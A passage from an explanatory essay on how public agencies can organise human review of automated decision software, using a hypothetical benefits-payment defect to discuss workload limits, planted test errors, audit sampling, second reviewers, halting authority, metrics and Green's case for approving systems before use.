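The repaired software should then produce correct outputs for the cases logged as errors, without making previously correct outputs wrong. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* describes a ten-step programme for improving alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Staff reviewed the data and clinical evidence, discussed possible changes with the people concerned, and tried the changes in a test environment before evaluating them. The EDPS also recommends re-evaluating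 the review procedure after an update, because reviewers' training may be out of date.

If the defect has lasted ten weeks, the software has produced 100 wrong outputs. Reviewers have corrected 60, and the other 40 people are still owed money. An agency that searched only its override log would miss them, because it would find only the 60 people it had already paid correctly. It should run the repaired software on all 200 claims from people with two employers. If reviewers worked around the defect by merging employers, the agency would have to search payroll records as well.

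Telling reviewers about the repair of a defect they reported takes a few minutes, and aviation law already requires something similar. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, one respondent had reported a software problem to both the incident system and technical support, "but no response or improvement followed". Physicians reported about 70% of incidents involving system reliability through formal channels, but only 29.7% of those involving usability. Usability problems, such as a confusing screen, may therefore go unrepaired unless someone asks about them. The evidence that replies lead to more reports is mostly indirect, and comes from staff who describe giving up after managers ignored them.

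### Workload limits and rotation

The EDPS's May 2026 checklist, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, lists dozens of measures that could support this process. It gives no evidence for individual measures, although the EDPS's 2025 report discusses some of them.

One measure is to limit how many cases each reviewer handles per shift, so that they have time to notice and describe errors. If a full check takes 12 minutes, the limit for a 420-minute shift would have to be 35 cases, and an office that now gives each reviewer 120 would need more than three times as many reviewers. The EDPS doesn't suggest a number, so an agency could formally adopt the measure with a limit of 120. People with little time stay closer to the software's suggestion, but we can't infer from this how many more errors reviewers would catch under a particular limit.

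The EDPS also recommends rotating reviewers across tasks so that they don't get too used to one. Its 2025 report describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to limit how long auditors and review panels serve, so that they don't become too close to the organisation they check. The EDPS cites no test of either idea.

Rotating reviewers between tasks can leave them with too little experience of each one. Each reviewer in the example gets a case affected by the defect about once every five weeks, so someone who changed tasks every month would often leave before seeing a second one. Rotation within a day seems safer because it would break up the long periods of monitoring that Bainbridge warned about and still let people learn where the system fails.

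### Planted errors

Airports in many countries must test their baggage screeners with Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener spots the weapon, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. It also reports that planted targets help people find rare ones in laboratory searches.

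The benefits office could give each reviewer one invented case with an error every week. About 4.4% of the cases reviewers saw would then contain errors, up from 2%, so they would have more reason to expect one. Fully checking the 50 invented cases would take ten hours a week. Someone would also have to write the cases and make sure they never led to a real payment. The EDPS recommends planting errors only when this harms neither reviewers' performance nor the people affected by decisions.

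After ten weeks, the office could use the results from 500 planted errors to estimate its overall detection rate to within about four percentage points. Estimates for individual reviewers would be much less precise. A reviewer who normally catches 60% of errors has about a one in six chance of catching four or fewer out of ten. The office could reasonably use the combined result to decide whether workloads are too high, but disciplining someone over ten cases would be unfair.

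Planted errors also have to be realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note that visual flaws and implausible scenarios can make the airport images look fake, which could make the tests less effective. Reviewers might similarly learn to recognise invented claimants. Even realistic tests cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

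### Sampled logs and second reviewers

Auditors who check a random sample of decisions can find errors that nobody thought to look for. A 10% sample, the rate the EDPS gives as an example, would be 200 cases a week here and take about 40 hours to check fully. In ten weeks, the auditors would see about 20 people with two employers and find that the software had been wrong about ten of them, including four cases where the reviewers had missed the error.

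The same sample would be poor at finding rare defects. If a defect affected one case in 10,000, the sample would include an affected case only about once a year. The EDPS therefore recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that people outside the sample may never learn of errors in their own cases. It gives no evidence that 10% is a good rate.

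For decisions with serious consequences, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check each case independently. If each of two reviewers catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. But some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If each reviewer catches 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half, together they catch 75%. A second reviewer roughly doubles the checking time, so an agency would probably use one for withdrawing a benefit but not for changing an address.

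The second reviewer can work separately or check the first reviewer's decision. The EDPS prefers separate judgements when the aim is to keep the first decision from influencing the second, while checking in sequence allows more reflection if time permits. Neither arrangement removes a bias that both reviewers share. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom saw AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Two reviewers with the same employer and the same targets could easily agree on an unfair decision.

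### Authority to halt the system

A repair can take months. Letting operators halt the system without reprisal, as the EDPS recommends, could prevent a lot of harm in the meantime, but a mistaken halt delays correct payments. An agency could limit these delays by letting any reviewer pause outputs for one group, such as people with two employers, and requiring a manager to decide within a day whether to continue the pause.

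Written authority may not be enough. According to the EDPS, the Polish job centre managers who opposed overrides did so because they feared scrutiny from above. Such managers would presumably fear a shutdown even more. The aviation rule that protects people who report their own honest mistakes is a useful model.

The checklist gives no evidence about how often reviewers halt a system, or how often they are right to do so. An agency could find out whether its reviewers feel able to halt one by running a drill on a copy of the system, with the same defect planted in many cases. If several reviewers notice the pattern but nobody halts the copy, the agency should ask them why.

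### Two studies of interfaces for reviewers

Reviewers' screens can help or hinder all of this. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people who had marked tests in computer science or psychology took part in design workshops in groups of three. In the first session, each group had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

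Most participants started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but they found this frustrating and realised they couldn't check everything. Some suggested concentrating on answers with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worse. Others wanted to look at students whom the AI might have failed unfairly. One participant who had searched for undeserved marks felt bad about taking them away, while another in the same group had a better experience trying to save students from failing. Reviewers may therefore prefer to look for some kinds of error over others, and an agency that wants to find both marks that are too high and marks that are too low should probably assign reviewers to look for each.

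In the second session, the four groups designed interfaces on paper, all with ways to sort or group the answers. Two groups deliberately left out accept and reject buttons for each test and provided only a single button to finish the task, so that reviewers wouldn't slip back into marking everything. This might save time, but it would leave no record of which tests anyone had looked at, and such records can matter when a court asks whether the review was real.

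Faas and colleagues drew twelve design considerations from workshop participants' ideas and research on job design. These include giving reviewers varied work, showing them the effect of their corrections and helping them keep in touch with colleagues. The workshops collected experiences and ideas, so they can't show whether designs based on these considerations would help reviewers catch more errors.

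In a three-month study by Faas and colleagues, tutors used some of these ideas in real work. Each week, every tutor had to review at least five conversations between statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave them four questionnaires. In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another and message students. They also received comments on their own feedback, and the researchers updated the assistant's instructions based on what the tutors had written.

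The tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing feature, which gave them a sense of community. Seven of the eight felt more competent at the task after the changes. But they used the new interface for only about three weeks, and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

The reviewers still didn't know whether their feedback improved the assistant. Faas and colleagues call this "not an interface problem but an oversight problem", because a better screen can't show reviewers the effect of feedback that nobody has used.

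The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One realised they had criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. This would be a serious problem for anyone grouping reports, since ten reports might reflect ten opinions about what the assistant should do. The researchers conclude that an interface can help people discuss the standard, but someone responsible for the system has to set it.

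### Measuring whether review works

An agency can measure the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, the accuracy of their overrides, and the time from the first report of a defect to its repair. The EDPS suggests tracking the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. Override frequency can help an agency notice changes, but it is a very bad target.

If 40 of a week's 2,000 outputs are wrong, reviewers who catch 60% of the errors and check before overriding will make 24 correct overrides. The table shows what could happen if managers set a target.

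| | No target | At least 5% overrides | At most 1% overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 24 | 100 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions left | 16 | 92 | 20 |

To reach 5%, the reviewers have to override 76 outputs they have no reason to think are wrong. They could do less harm by changing each payment by a penny, but the override log would then be useless for finding defects. To stay under 1%, they have to leave four errors they noticed uncorrected. The EDPS describes a related failure in Robodebt, where performance targets rewarded the number of debt notices and many employees processed them without proper review.

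Measuring the accuracy of overrides avoids some of this. Someone rechecks a random sample of overrides without knowing which answers came from the software and which from the reviewer. This gives an estimate of *p*, the share of overrides where the software was wrong. But a reviewer who overrode only one glaring error a month would get a perfect score, so the agency also needs to recheck some accepted outputs or look at the results from planted errors.

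Time to repair matters because, in the example, each week of delay produces ten more wrong outputs, and nobody corrects four of them. A repair after two weeks leaves eight people underpaid until the agency finds them, and a repair after 12 weeks leaves 48. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found that faults in hospital alert systems often lasted a long time.

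Managers can make this measure look better by opening an investigation late or closing it early. Timing should therefore start with the first override or report that turns out to involve the defect, and stop only when the repaired system gives the right output for the cases it previously got wrong. An agency should also count defects it has not yet repaired, because otherwise it can improve its average by leaving the hardest ones unrepaired.

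### Should institutions have to justify a system first?

A good review process might make it easier for an agency to keep a system it should never have adopted. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green also found that, as a result, the promise of oversight makes faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing their problems. Agencies and software companies can then avoid responsibility for the harm, often by leaving the reviewer to take the blame.

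Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The public would then have to be able to review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

The agency could run a trial of the benefits software with planted errors, using ordinary reviewers with their normal workload. If the reviewers caught 60% of the errors, the agency would have to explain publicly why it was acceptable to let the other 40% through, which is a much harder question than whether a human will be "in the loop".

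In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) similarly complains that review shifts the burden from technology companies to reviewers with little power. Auditors can find a common defect by checking one decision in ten, so Clyde goes too far in arguing that nobody would need the automation if there were enough people to review every decision faithfully.

A good reply to Green is that review catches faults that earlier testing misses. Of 68 alert faults collected from American healthcare institutions, more were discovered through user reports than by any other means, according to Healthcare IT News. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, a study of an Australian health district, technical staff said they often depended on clinicians to tell them about errors. "You don't have anything that can alert you," one explained.

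Many faults also begin after a system has passed its tests. Wright and colleagues identified causes including software upgrades, changes to codes, accidental edits to rules and failures in other systems. A test in 2019 would not have shown how the Mayo Clinic's isolation alert would behave when a mask rule ended in 2023. Green also accepts that hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

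This evidence covers only discovered faults, so it can't show how many remain undiscovered. Wright and colleagues found it particularly difficult to detect alerts that fail to appear, and nobody can override a warning they never see. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes their conclusion that testing, monitoring and feedback were all inadequate to catch faults before they reached users. The reply therefore shows that testing is not enough, but not that reviewers catch everything testing misses.

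It also doesn't answer Green's objection to systems that are wrong from the start. Careful reviewers could have corrected many of the Robodebt debts, but they could not have made income averaging lawful. Officials had noticed the legal problem before the scheme began, and an independent body with the power to refuse approval could have acted on that warning before anyone received a debt notice.

An approved system therefore still needs checking, but the prospect of later review is a poor reason to approve a system without evidence. Approval could also last for a fixed period, say two years. To renew it, the agency would have to publish the defects that reviewers and auditors had found, how long each repair took and how many people the agency had compensated.
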